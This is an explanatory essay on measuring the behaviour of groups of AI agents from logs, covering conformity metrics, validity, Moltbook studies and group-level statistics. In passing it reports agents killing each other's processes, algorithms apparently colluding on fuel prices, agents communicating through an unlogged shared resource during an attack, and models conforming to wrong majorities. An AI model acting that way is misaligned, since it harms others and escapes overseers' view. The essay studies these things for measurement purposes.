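# Measuring the behaviour of groups of AI agents from their actions, messages and shared environment

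## Groups of AI agents and the basics of measurement

An AI agent is an AI system that observes an environment and acts in it, usually to pursue a goal that someone has set. Chess programs and self-driving cars are both agents. Most of the agents that companies now use for office and software work are built on a large language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text. Additional software lets the model use tools, keep notes and exchange messages. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary case in which such agents need one another. A human-resources agent processing a new employee needs an IT agent to open accounts and a finance agent to set up payroll.

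Two or more agents form a group when they can affect one another, either by sending messages or by changing something they share. This shared environment may be a code repository, a market, a job queue or a forum. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its experiments with several kinds of shared environment. In one, up to 80 agents spent twelve hours building a browser game in a common repository. In another, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and reviewed each other's findings on a forum. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees.

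### What the observer sees

The observer is whoever measures such a group. The observer has the interaction record, a time-stamped log of who did what, who sent which message to whom, and how the environment changed. The observer does not have the models' weights (the numbers set during training), their activations (the values computed as the model runs) or their private reasoning (the text that many models write before they answer and that other agents never see). Marketplace operators, regulators and firms whose agents negotiate with a supplier's agents are usually in this position, because somebody else owns the models.

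Project Deal illustrates the strengths of this position. People whose agent ran on the stronger of two models got objectively better outcomes, but a survey afterwards found that people with the weaker model had not noticed their disadvantage. The trades therefore provided information that the participants lacked. However, a record of trades cannot show why an agent accepted a poor price.

### Why testing the members is not enough

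Testing each agent alone and inferring the group's behaviour from the results would take less work than testing the group, and most published safety testing covers only single agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson found only two exceptions in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. These were some basic multi-agent capability tests for Anthropic's Opus 5 and a competitive business simulation named Vending Bench Arena.

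Testing agents alone can miss the effects of interaction, even when no member of the group is hostile. In the security task of *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), agents decide whether to escalate or dismiss alerts. Agents judged two alerts similarly when alone, but once they interacted, they responded to the two alerts very differently, even before the experimenters added any adversaries.

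*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, according to the agents' goals and whether cooperation among them is desirable. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on a rule of pulling over to the left, which they took from Indian driving conventions. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without this training. Each model would presumably have passed if tested alone on its own country's rule.

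They define conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for one agent without being worse for the others. They cite a benchmark in which language models manage a shared fishery, a pasture or industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Anthropic produced a cruder conflict by telling three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language and none aware at first of the others. Although each copy's instruction was unobjectionable, the copies mistook one another for saboteurs and began killing each other's processes.

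Collusion is coordination that benefits the agents involved at the expense of others whom the rules should protect. After German petrol stations adopted price-setting algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues say the figures strongly suggest that the algorithms adapted to collude. Investigators observed prices rather than collusion itself, so this conclusion needs an argument connecting the two. Testing one algorithm by itself would have shown only that it set profitable prices.

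### From a concept to a number

Collusion is a construct, meaning a property that we want to know about but cannot observe directly. A metric is a rule that turns an interaction record into a number or category meant to stand for the construct. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review for economists, describes measurement as a function $m$ that maps the world $U$, with all its detail, to a much simpler $m(U)$. This simplification is deliberate, because a measure that kept every detail would be useless. But many functions can share a name while keeping different features of $U$, and they may support different conclusions.

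*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level measurement framework from the social sciences to AI. The background concept is the loose collection of meanings that people attach to a word. The systematized concept narrows these to an explicit definition that ties the word to observable things. The measurement instrument is the procedure that implements the definition, such as a scoring rule, a classifier or a set of guidelines for human raters. The measurements are the results of applying the instrument to data. According to *Position*, AI researchers often go straight from the word to the instrument, which makes it hard to know what they have measured.

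The background concept behind the sentence "these agents conform" has several meanings. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses one from psychology, aligning one's judgment with a perceived majority. Psychologists also distinguish informational conformity, which serves accuracy, from normative conformity, which serves acceptance by the group. Anthropic's "failures from conformity" include an episode in which 30 agents built on the same model came online together and 18 of them gave a code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic explains that copies of a model with similar instructions act alike, which requires no influence between agents.

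A systematized concept has to choose. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, count an agent as conforming when it abandons the answer it gives alone and adopts the specific wrong answer that the others endorse. For trial $i$, let $a_i$ be the solitary answer, $g_i$ the answer given in company and $w_i$ the others' wrong answer. Over $n$ trials the conformity rate is then

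$$C = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\, i : a_i \neq w_i \ \text{and}\ g_i = w_i \,\}\bigr|.$$

The 18 matching branch names drop out, since nobody changed an answer. So does following a majority that happens to be right.

The test consists of nine sets of questions, each with one correct answer, and a prompt listing the answers of seven peers who all make the same mistake. When the peers had no group label, 12 models with openly available weights conformed on an average of 13.3% of trials. The average was 16.7% when the peers were said to belong to the model's own group and 7.6% when they were said to belong to another. With unlabelled peers, it was 6.7% when the models reasoned in writing before answering. Without written reasoning, one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, conformed to unlabelled peers on 40.8% of trials, and no other model exceeded 16.9%. Excluding Llama-3.2-3B would lower the 13.3% average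 to about 10.8%.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) reports conformity of 64 to 94% across eight models, but it defines conformity differently. YS has 20 agents discuss a policy, gives 16 of them a private belief against it, and counts how many of those 16 make neutral or supportive public statements. This measures a gap between private belief and public speech, in a discussion with no correct answer. The 94% and 13.3% figures measure different concepts, so even with better data it would be a mistake to conclude from them that one set of models is seven times as conformist.

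The two definitions also require different information. YS uses private beliefs, which its experiment assigned. Soffer and colleagues use solitary answers, which they collected by asking each model alone first. The record of a working group normally contains neither, because it holds $g_i$ but no $a_i$.

It is even harder to tell from outside whether an agent conforms to be accurate or to be accepted, which is called normative conformity. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, found signs of normative conformity in up to five of six models. Their analysis of the models' internal vectors suggests that the two kinds of conformity may have different mechanisms even though they look the same in behaviour. An outside observer cannot inspect those vectors but can sometimes vary the circumstances. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026)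 reports that conformity rises when ballots are named instead of secret, or when the peers are colleagues the model will keep working with. Neither change adds information about the right answer, so the rise is evidence of normative conformity.

### Reliable and wrong

Reliability is the degree to which a metric gives the same result when someone measures the same thing again. Classical test theory, which Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, summarise for a paper on job tests, writes an observed score as a true score plus error, $X = T + E$, and defines reliability as

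$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2},$$

the share of the variance in scores that is not error. Suppose conformity scores across a set of groups have a variance of 25, and repeated measurement traces 5 of that to error. Reliability is then 20/25, or 0.8.

The name "true score" is misleading, because $T$ is the average that endless repetition would produce, and that average can be wrong. If the instrument reads 12 points too low for every group, $T$ is also 12 points too low, but neither variance changes and reliability is still 0.8. Construct validity is separate from reliability. It is the degree to which the evidence supports interpreting a metric's values as values of the construct, and repeating the measurement cannot establish it.

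YS's study scores each public statement with a keyword list, which counts words such as "concerns" or "harmful" as opposition and "reasonable" or "good idea" as support. The same text always gets the same score, which is partly why YS chose the method. On 100 scenarios with the model GPT-4o-mini, the list put conformity at 57.8%, while human raters put it at 70.1%. The two agreed on 82% of their classifications. If all these figures describe the same items, the list missed conformity that the raters found in about 15% of items and reported conformity that they did not find in about 3%. Because most of these errors go in one direction, more data would not average them out. A list that ignores negation would make such an error by counting "I have no concerns" as opposition.

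YS calls the metric conservative on this evidence, which seems fair for GPT-4o-mini. But the human check covered only that model. The metric scores statements that match no keyword as neutral and counts them as conforming, so a model that dissents politely, in words missing from the list, would look more conformist than it is. The metric could therefore overstate conformity for some of the other seven models, and the ranking among them is less certain than the finding that conformity is common.

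A deterministic scorer does not guarantee stable results either. YS's main table gives GPT-4o-mini 64.2% over 100 scenarios, but the same kind of scorer produced 57.8% in the validation exercise.

### Evidence for validity

Researchers have no directly visible "true conformity" to check a metric against, so they collect several kinds of evidence.

Content evidence shows that a metric covers the whole construct as defined, including the parts that are awkward to measure. AI testing often fails to cover the whole construct. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight or self-replication.

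Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct, as when human raters and a keyword list classify the same statements alike. Discriminant evidence is lack of agreement with measures of different constructs. The branch names show why an observer needs both. If the observer had defined conformity as the share of agents making the most popular choice, that group would have scored 18/30, or 60%, but the score would have reflected the agents' shared model rather than conformity.

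A metric has predictive evidence when it correctly forecasts a separate outcome that the construct should affect. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, for example, a calibration based on some attacked groups also predicted how groups responded to numbers of hostile agents that the researchers had left out of the calibration, and how larger populations responded.

Consequential evidence concerns the effects, intended or not, of adopting the metric. Suppose a company picks whichever prompt gives the lowest score on the measure of Soffer and colleagues, which counts only cases of giving in to a wrong majority. They cite work finding that written reasoning, which lowers the score, also makes models less willing to accept a correct majority. The company could therefore end up with agents that ignore good advice, even though the score improved.

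All of this evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score, rather than the score itself. Peh and colleagues describe this as the accepted view of validity in psychological testing. Wallach and colleagues add that anyone who moves an instrument to a new context has to examine its validity again. For example, the 13.3% figure is well supported as a description of how 12 models answered test questions shown beside seven identical wrong answers. It is less well supported as a forecast for other models and prompts, because one model pulls the average up and written reasoning halves it. It provides very little evidence about agents reviewing each other's code, because the peers in the experiment were lines in a prompt. *In Search of Machine Normativity* proposes a test, still to be run, that would place such models in a genuine group whose members can reward or punish disagreement.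 Even with a valid conformity rate, a company deciding whether agent-reviewed code needs a human reviewer would still have to decide how much conformity it can tolerate.

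## What the interaction record contains and what it leaves out

An observer who cannot look inside the models can compute only what the interaction record allows. The record is a list of events, and a complete entry for one event has seven parts:

$$e = (t,\ i,\ a,\ R,\ s,\ s',\ p).$$

Here $t$ is the time, $i$ the agent that acted, $a$ the action (including the text of any message) and $R$ the set of receivers. The symbols $s$ and $s'$ are the states of the shared environment before and after the action. The provenance $p$ is whatever triggered the action, such as a timer, another agent's message or a human instruction.

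The invented log below covers about four minutes of work by three coding agents that share a file called spec.txt.

| Line | Time | Agent | Action | Receivers | File before → after | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:05 | A | Message: A will write the parser | B, C | v1 → v1 | Task prompt |
| 2 | 10:01:20 | B | Writes spec.txt | – | v1 → v2 | Task prompt |
| 3 | 10:03:10 | C | Reads spec.txt | – | v2 → v2 | Task prompt |
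| 4 | 10:03:40 | C | Message: asks whether an amount of zero is valid | B | v2 → v2 | Line 3 |
| 5 | 10:04:20 | B | Writes spec.txt | – | v2 → v3 | Instruction from B's owner |

The times show that C asked its question 30 seconds after reading the file, and that B changed the file 40 seconds after the question. If the log recorded times only to the minute, lines 3 and 4 would both be marked 10:03, and an observer could not tell whether C read the file before asking. The agent names show that B made both changes. If all three agents used one service account, the log would still contain two messages and two writes, but an observer could not tell which agent depended on which.

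The receivers give three directed ties: A to B, A to C and C to B. Reciprocity, the share of ties that run in both directions, is zero. But B also wrote a file that C then read, which adds a tie from B to C. Two of the four ties now connect B and C in opposite directions, so reciprocity is 0.5. If the log didn't include file reads, measured reciprocity would still be zero.

The observer needs the file versions to check whether B's second change settled C's question, because without them the log would show only that B wrote something. Provenance also matters most for this line of the log, because the timestamps suggest that B answered C within 40 seconds, but the change came from B's owner, who may never have seen the question.

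Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, built a record much like this one for 1,902 runs of coding tasks. They treat both agents and files as nodes in a network. Each message, file write and file read is a directed edge, recorded with its time, its size and the number of tokens used (tokens are the units of text that a model processes). Four linked tables hold the nodes, edges, turns and runs. The number of messages grew almost with the square of team size, but the recorded times showed that much of this growth came from a round of introductions early in each run, rather than from a continuing need for more talk in larger teams. In one round where each of $n$ agents writes once to every other, the team sends $n(n-1)$ messages, which is 12 for four agents and 56 for eight.

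*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) points to Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute that attaches provenance to each message so that analysts can reconstruct causal chains. The paper also proposes measuring the fraction of outputs whose rationale nobody can reconstruct from the logs. Even good provenance identifies only what prompted an agent or what it had received, and does not prove that the agent would have acted differently otherwise.

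### The gaps in Moltbook's record

Moltbook is a Reddit-style social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Its agents typically run on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent at set intervals and lets it act. Within days, agents were debating their own consciousness, posting manifestos against humanity and promoting a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Because the posts are public, at least a dozen studies have used them. The record has every kind of gap an outside observer is likely to encounter.

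A name in Moltbook's record does not establish which agent acted, or even that an agent did. The platform claimed 1.5 million agents, but *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, put the number of human owners behind them at about 17,000, or one for every 88 agents. Nothing stopped a person from registering agents in a loop, and the platform could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a human with a script. Wiz also found the site's database open to anyone. Outsiders could take over any account and edit any post, which Wiz confirmed by editing one.

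Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found signs of a shared operator, such as numbered names, simultaneous activity or duplicate posts, in 3,734 of 27,269 accounts (13.7%). In the largest operation, 136 accounts posted the same text for creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times. An observer measuring conformity would have to decide whether this was agreement among 136 agents or one owner's instruction.

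**Unlogged channels.** Wiz found 4,060 private conversations between agents, which the public data do not include. For *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) could not collect voters' identities, replies to comments, or more than 100 comments on any post. Destefanis and Aste designed their own logging, but it misses files that agents open through the command line. Agents may also create channels that nobody planned. Anderson describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacking the AI company Hugging Face communicated through a shared resource not meant for messages. A log of their official messages would have missed this communication.

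An event missing from the record may not have happened, or it may have happened without being recorded. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, recommend reporting "not detected" separately from "not enough evidence to judge". In their simulated system, 17 of 72 test units lacked enough evidence before the search for faults began.

The boundaries of the group are unclear because public data contain only accounts that posted or commented, so an agent that reads and never writes is missing. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) counted 6,159 active agents in the first three and a half days. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) counted 120,811 accounts that had posted by 9 March. Treating these accounts as one group of that size would be misleading, because 92.7% of those with at least five actions had become inactive before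 the data ended.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that, among posts that received comments, the median wait for the first comment was 55 seconds. Timestamps recorded only to the minute would not show the order of many such exchanges.

A collection of posts does not include what the agents had read before writing them. Moltbook's agents repeatedly download instruction files from the platform and follow them. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old versions of these files from a web archive and found six changes. In mid-February, posts surged to 148,897 a day while comments fell below 10,000, and after 1 March daily posts halved. The researchers trace both shifts to new instructions. Without the files, an observer might have concluded that the agents were influencing one another.

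Such gaps can greatly change a simple number. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) and four of the studies above all computed Moltbook's reciprocity.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 13,875 | 115,031 | 19.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January–5 February | 137,485 | 345,580 | 4.1% |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | 20,040 | 192,410 | about 1% |
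| Li | 27 January–10 February | 226,938 | 447,043 | 1.1% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million | 3.3% |

Part of the difference comes from how the studies define a tie. Holtz draws a tie from each commenter to whoever wrote the post or comment being answered, so if X comments on Y's post and Y replies to that comment, the pair counts as reciprocal. Li, like Price and colleagues, counts only comments made directly on posts, so Y would have to comment on one of X's posts. But Zhang and colleagues also include replies to comments and still get 4.1%, so the definition cannot explain the whole difference.

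Measured reciprocity also depends on how much of the network a crawl captures. Price and colleagues have about a seventh as many posts as Zhang and colleagues, although their period is three days longer. If a crawl captures each tie independently with probability $c$, measured reciprocity falls to about $c$ times its true value, because a returned tie is visible only if the crawl captures both directions. All five figures are below the 20 to 70% that these studies cite for human networks, although Holtz's is only just below. The finding that Moltbook's agents return contact less often than people do therefore looks fairly safe, but the exact rate looks uncertain.

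### Inferring autonomy from timing

The main dispute about Moltbook is whether its agents or their owners produced the behaviour that made it famous. Li tried to settle this from the times of posts. OpenClaw wakes agents on a cycle called a heartbeat, which Li puts at four hours or more. An agent left to its schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a human who prompts it at odd moments should make the intervals uneven. Li measures this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. For gaps $g_1, \dots, g_n$ with mean $\bar g$,

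$$\mathrm{CoV} = \frac{1}{\bar g}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(g_j-\bar g)^2}.$$

An account with gaps of 3.8, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.2 hours has a mean gap of 4 hours, a standard deviation of 0.14 hours and a CoV of 0.04. An account with gaps of 0.5, 1, 2 and 12.5 hours has the same mean, but its standard deviation is 4.94 hours and its CoV is 1.23.

Li classifies accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced and the rest as ambiguous. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous. The other 82% of all accounts posted too rarely to classify.

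The cut-offs work only if a scheduled agent posts at nearly every heartbeat. By Li's own description, however, an agent decides at each heartbeat whether to post at all. Suppose it posts with probability $q$ each time, independently of what it did before. The number of heartbeats between posts then has mean $1/q$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1-q}/q$, so

$$\mathrm{CoV} = \sqrt{1-q}.$$

An agent that posts at half its heartbeats scores 0.71, which is ambiguous, and it must post at more than three quarters of them to score below 0.5. The heartbeat may also be much shorter than Li assumed, since Zerhoudi and colleagues give OpenClaw's default as 30 minutes. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes and posts once every four hours on average has $q = 1/8$ and a CoV of 0.94, close to the human-influenced range, even if nobody has touched it since it was set up. Li reports that moving the cut-offs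 by 0.1 left the main patterns intact, but this does not test the assumption behind the cut-offs.

Regular timing is also poor evidence that humans did not intervene. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the owners of 53 Moltbook agents that ran on a regular schedule. Fifty had changed their agent's setup, and about two thirds made changes at least weekly. These owners had unusually distinctive agents, so the proportions may be lower elsewhere, but the survey shows that an agent can run on a regular schedule while its owner frequently steers it.

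Setup also has large effects on agents' behaviour. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), Wilson, Dang and colleagues ran thirteen Moltbook agents on timers. Changing only the file that describes an agent's personality moved the average length of its contributions from 9 words to 261.

In Li's study, four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the initial data. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, which Li takes as evidence that one person was running them with a script. That seems plausible, although the comments varied more than usual in content, which Li acknowledges is evidence against a single operator. But if a person with a script can produce such precise timing, regular timing alone cannot establish that an account is autonomous.

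### The evidence for the timing method

Li relies mainly on a natural experiment. After the security breach, Moltbook reportedly went offline for 44 hours and reset every agent's credentials, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated accounts returned first, which would support the classification. (The 36.9% is itself hard to square with the 54.8% that Li reports for irregular accounts elsewhere.)

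This test is much weaker than it looks, partly because the outage makes accounts' posting times irregular. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with twenty such gaps and one 44-hour gap from the outage, has a CoV of 1.44, so Li's rule would classify it as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but doesn't describe removing the outage gap. Accounts that were active before the shutdown and came back quickly would therefore tend to look irregular whoever ran them.

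Li also interprets opposite results as support for the method. The autonomous share rose from 9.2% around the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after the restart, which Li attributes to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before human operators re-engaged. If either kind of account returning first counts as support, the order of return is not a test of the method.

Even the dates of the shutdown are doubtful. According to Li's methods section, the site was offline from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, or about 68 hours. Li's introduction puts the start on 1 February, which would make it about 44 hours. Either way, there should have been no activity on 2 February. Yet Li counts 101 comments from the four heavy commenters that day, Price and colleagues quote a post from that day, and Zerhoudi and colleagues report a spike in activity around that date. Until someone explains this discrepancy,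 the shutdown adds little support.

Li had also planned to check timing against other signals that "should correlate with human influence". These included content, such as promotional language or phrases that report a completed task, and ownership, such as whether the linked Twitter account had any followers. Neither had a significant association with timing (Cramér's V was 0.04 for both, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). Li then concluded that timing, content and ownership are separate dimensions of human involvement.

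An owner can schedule advertisements, or prompt an agent at random moments to write philosophy. If owners do this, the CoV measures at most whether humans trigger posts at irregular times, not human influence in general, so "54.8% human-influenced" is the wrong label for the result. If all three signals were supposed to measure the same thing, as Li originally expected, the search for convergent evidence failed.

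A third possibility is that the content measure was too crude to find a real association. It matched keywords, and thread depth was known for only 23 of 226,938 posts. The paper is inconsistent about whether a language model also scored the posts. It also reports that accounts with irregular timing cluster in spam and promotional topics. That would be some convergent evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with a V of 0.04. The fairest conclusion is that the comparison neither refutes nor supports the timing method. A low correlation is a good sign only when researchers have said beforehand that the two measures should differ and have separate evidence that each one works.

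The same weakness affects Li's best-known conclusion, that humans drove the viral stories. Li traced six themes to the accounts that first posted them and could classify the timing of four of those accounts. Three were irregular, one was ambiguous and none was regular. But only 15.3% of classified accounts were regular, so four accounts picked at random would have about a 51% chance ($0.847^4$) of including no regular one.

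Li also counts a theme as human-seeded if its share of posts fell by more than half after the restart. The anti-human manifestos qualified this way, although their first poster had an ambiguous CoV of 0.88. But every agent needed a human to reconnect it, so a fall does not show who chose the theme. Better evidence comes from Harlan Stewart, a researcher Li cites, who found that several viral screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. Human involvement is quite likely, but the timing data add little evidence for it.

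### Other conclusions from similar records

Zerhoudi and colleagues used the same statistic and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They examined the 100 most active accounts that were still running near the end of their data, counting comments as well as posts. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, which the researchers call automation because the accounts acted in bursts too fast for a person. The busiest account performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions.

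Each interpretation could be right about the accounts it describes, since people with irregular habits and scripts that work in bursts both produce a high CoV. Dividing by the mean removes the speed of posting, which was more informative in this case. But extreme speed rules out only a person typing each message, and a person could still have started the script.

*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) uses posting volume instead. It reports one account with 6,384 posts in 15 days and considers the overall pattern consistent with substantial automation, but it did not independently check that the accounts were non-human. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which they take as indirect evidence that people run most agents interactively. Sleeping laptops could also explain this pattern. OpenClaw runs on the owner's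 machine, so an agent on a laptop would stop whenever the laptop slept, producing a daily cycle and a high CoV without any prompting.

Human influence may also leave no trace in timing. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the agents as closer to programmable personas than to independent actors, because owners write the files that set their beliefs and posting rules. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) found that agents resemble their owners, even among about 5,300 agents whose owners had written no profile for them.

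This affects studies that treat accounts as agents with their own reactions. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 accounts for a month, reports that agents post more after receiving many upvotes and that they enforce community norms. An owner who notices the upvotes and prompts the agent again would produce the same increase in posting, so calling it an agent's response to social reward requires evidence that the agent responded rather than its owner. The increase need not contradict studies that call interaction on Moltbook hollow, since posting can rise after upvotes even when reciprocity is low and threads are shallow.

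Some researchers decline to attribute the behaviour to the agents themselves. Price and colleagues write that public traces alone cannot show how much of it comes from human prompting and how much from agent autonomy. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) presents its results as patterns on the platform rather than evidence about independent agents. This caution seems right for the public record, but it may not be needed for every record.

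Li acknowledges that the method lacks a set of accounts known to be autonomous or human-prompted. Researchers could create one with a setup like that of Wilson and colleagues, whose timers started about 400 sessions per agent in a week and who knew each agent's model and instructions. Researchers could leave some agents on their timers, have people prompt others at recorded moments, and count how often Li's cut-offs classify each kind correctly. Owners and platforms could avoid much of the guesswork by having the software log whether a timer, another agent's mention or a person triggered each post.

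## Defining a group property before measuring it

Even with a complete log, an observer has to decide how facts about single agents combine into a fact about the group. Organisational psychologists have long had the same problem, because they usually question employees individually but want to draw conclusions about a team or company. Chan (1998), in *Functional Relations Among Constructs in the Same Content Domain at Different Levels*, describes five ways of getting from members to a group, which he calls composition models. They require different calculations, so one log can produce group scores that disagree.

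### How members make up a group property

In an additive model, the group property is a sum or an average, and differences among members do not matter. The compute a team of agents uses is additive, but the number of distinct security flaws it finds is not, because two agents may report the same flaw and a sum would count it twice.

In a direct consensus model, the property exists only if the members agree. Suppose six agents review a change to a program and each rates its safety from 1 to 5. The claim that the reviewers consider the change safe is about a shared judgment, so a high average rating is not enough to support it.

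Chan's referent-shift model also requires agreement, but each member describes the group instead of itself. Averaging workers' confidence in their own ability, for example, does not measure their confidence in their team. A researcher applying this model to AI reviewers would ask each agent whether the other reviewers would approve the change, rather than whether it would approve the change itself. The two answers could easily differ in a group like YS's, where most agents that privately opposed a policy did not say so in public. An outside observer can measure agents' beliefs about the group only by asking them or by finding messages in which they describe each other's views.

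In a dispersion model, the group property is the spread among members. If every agent in a security team examines the same few files, the team covers little of the program even though each agent works well. Here the observer would measure how much the agents' choices of files vary.

A process model compares how one member does something over time with how the group does something similar. An agent working alone may write, test and repair code, while a team may divide those steps among three agents. Chan requires a group-level counterpart for every essential part of the individual process. An observer could therefore measure how long a fault lasts before any agent repairs it. The average time that agents take to repair their own faults would leave out faults that one agent introduces and another repairs.

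Kozlowski and Klein, in *A Multilevel Approach to Theory and Research in Organizations*, separate shared properties, on which members converge, from configural properties, which depend on how members' different contributions combine. They also describe global properties, such as group size, which do not come from members' characteristics and which one informed person can report. For some configural properties, a single member can decide the outcome. The slowest climber sets the pace of a mountaineering team, and one juror can prevent a verdict. Similarly, if one of 45 agents posts a password on a public forum, the group has leaked it however careful the other 44 were, so the agents' average carefulness is the wrong measure.

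A group can also have a property that none of its members has. The philosopher Christian List, interviewed by Franklin and Rachman (2026) in *Q&A*, describes a 1990s study in which Nicholas Miller invented a student who gave the class's most common answer to every exam question. This student did much better than the class average. Suppose three agents answer three questions and each gets a different one wrong. Every agent scores 2 out of 3, but the majority answers are all correct. Reciprocity is another such property, because a returned tie needs two agents. So is synergy, the information that agents carry only jointly.

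### When an average is justified

The three invented groups of reviewers below have the same mean rating. The last column gives a measure of agreement called $r_{wg}$.

| Group | Safety ratings | Mean | Variance | $r_{wg}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Scattered | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Split | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3 | 4.8 | −1.4 |

A company that accepted every change with a mean rating of at least 3 would treat these groups alike, even though only reviewers in the agreeing group consider the change moderately safe. In the split group, three reviewers may have noticed a serious fault that the others missed.

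Chan warns against confusing low agreement with high disagreement. The scattered group has no common view, while the split group contains two camps whose members agree perfectly with each other. He recommends plotting the ratings before interpreting their variance, since two peaks may mean the observer has combined two different groups. If the three low ratings all came from agents built on one model and the high ones from agents built on another, the observer should analyse the two sets separately.

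An additive property such as cost needs no agreement, so the observer can simply add or average. A shared judgment does need it, and Kozlowski and Klein call the mean ambiguous and questionable when members have not converged. Many researchers check for agreement with the index that James, Demaree and Wolf (1983) describe in *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias*. It compares the variance of the actual ratings, $s^2$, with the variance $\sigma_E^2$ that ratings would have if there were no real agreement:

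$$r_{wg} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma_E^2}.$$

If raters without real agreement chose each of $A$ options equally often, the expected variance would be

$$\sigma_E^2 = \frac{A^2-1}{12},$$

which is 2 on a five-point scale. The agreeing group therefore scores $1 - 0.4/2 = 0.8$.

The index requires a question that measures what it should and a scale with roughly equal steps. It also depends on the choice of $\sigma_E^2$, which is a particular problem for copies of one model. James and colleagues warn that a habit shared by all the raters, such as preferring the middle of the scale or the socially desirable answer, looks just like agreement. They recommend replacing the uniform distribution with one that includes the habit. For raters who lean towards the middle, they suggest a triangular distribution with a variance of 1.33, which would lower the agreeing group's score from 0.8 to 0.7.

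Researchers studying people usually have to guess this distribution. An observer who can query the model could estimate it by asking fresh copies to rate changes that contain nothing to judge, much as James and colleagues suggest showing people a rating scale with no question attached. If those ratings also had a variance of 0.4, $r_{wg}$ would be 0, and the apparent agreement would reflect only the model's habits. An observer who cannot query the model can follow the advice of James and colleagues to calculate the index for several plausible distributions and report the range.

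O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, lists further problems. James and colleagues treat negative values as sampling error, and researchers usually reset them to zero. This would give the split group the same score as the scattered one and hide the two camps. The multi-question version of the index also rises with the number of questions. On a five-point scale, an average variance of 1.5 gives 0.25 for one question but 0.77 for ten. Many researchers accept any value above 0.70 as sufficient agreement. O'Neill traces this cutoff to little more than a phone call. It would be better to choose a threshold based on how much harm averaging over a real disagreement would do.

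High agreement within every group does not establish that the property belongs to the groups. In Chan's example, departments' average scores differ between companies but not within them, which suggests that the property belongs to the companies rather than the departments. Likewise, if all groups built on the same model have the same average, but the average differs between models, the property probably belongs to the models. The intraclass correlation is a single number that compares variation between groups with variation within them.

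### Inferences from one level to another

The ecological fallacy is to assume that a relationship among groups also holds among their members. Suppose two agents work on an easy project. One sends 2 messages and makes 4 errors, and the other sends 4 messages and makes 2 errors. On a hard project, one agent sends 6 messages and makes 8 errors, and the other sends 8 messages and makes 6 errors. The averages are 3 messages and 3 errors on the easy project, and 7 of each on the hard one, so agents that send more messages seem to make more errors. But within each project, the agent that sends more messages makes fewer errors. A manager who saw only the averages might tell agents to communicate less and end up with more errors.

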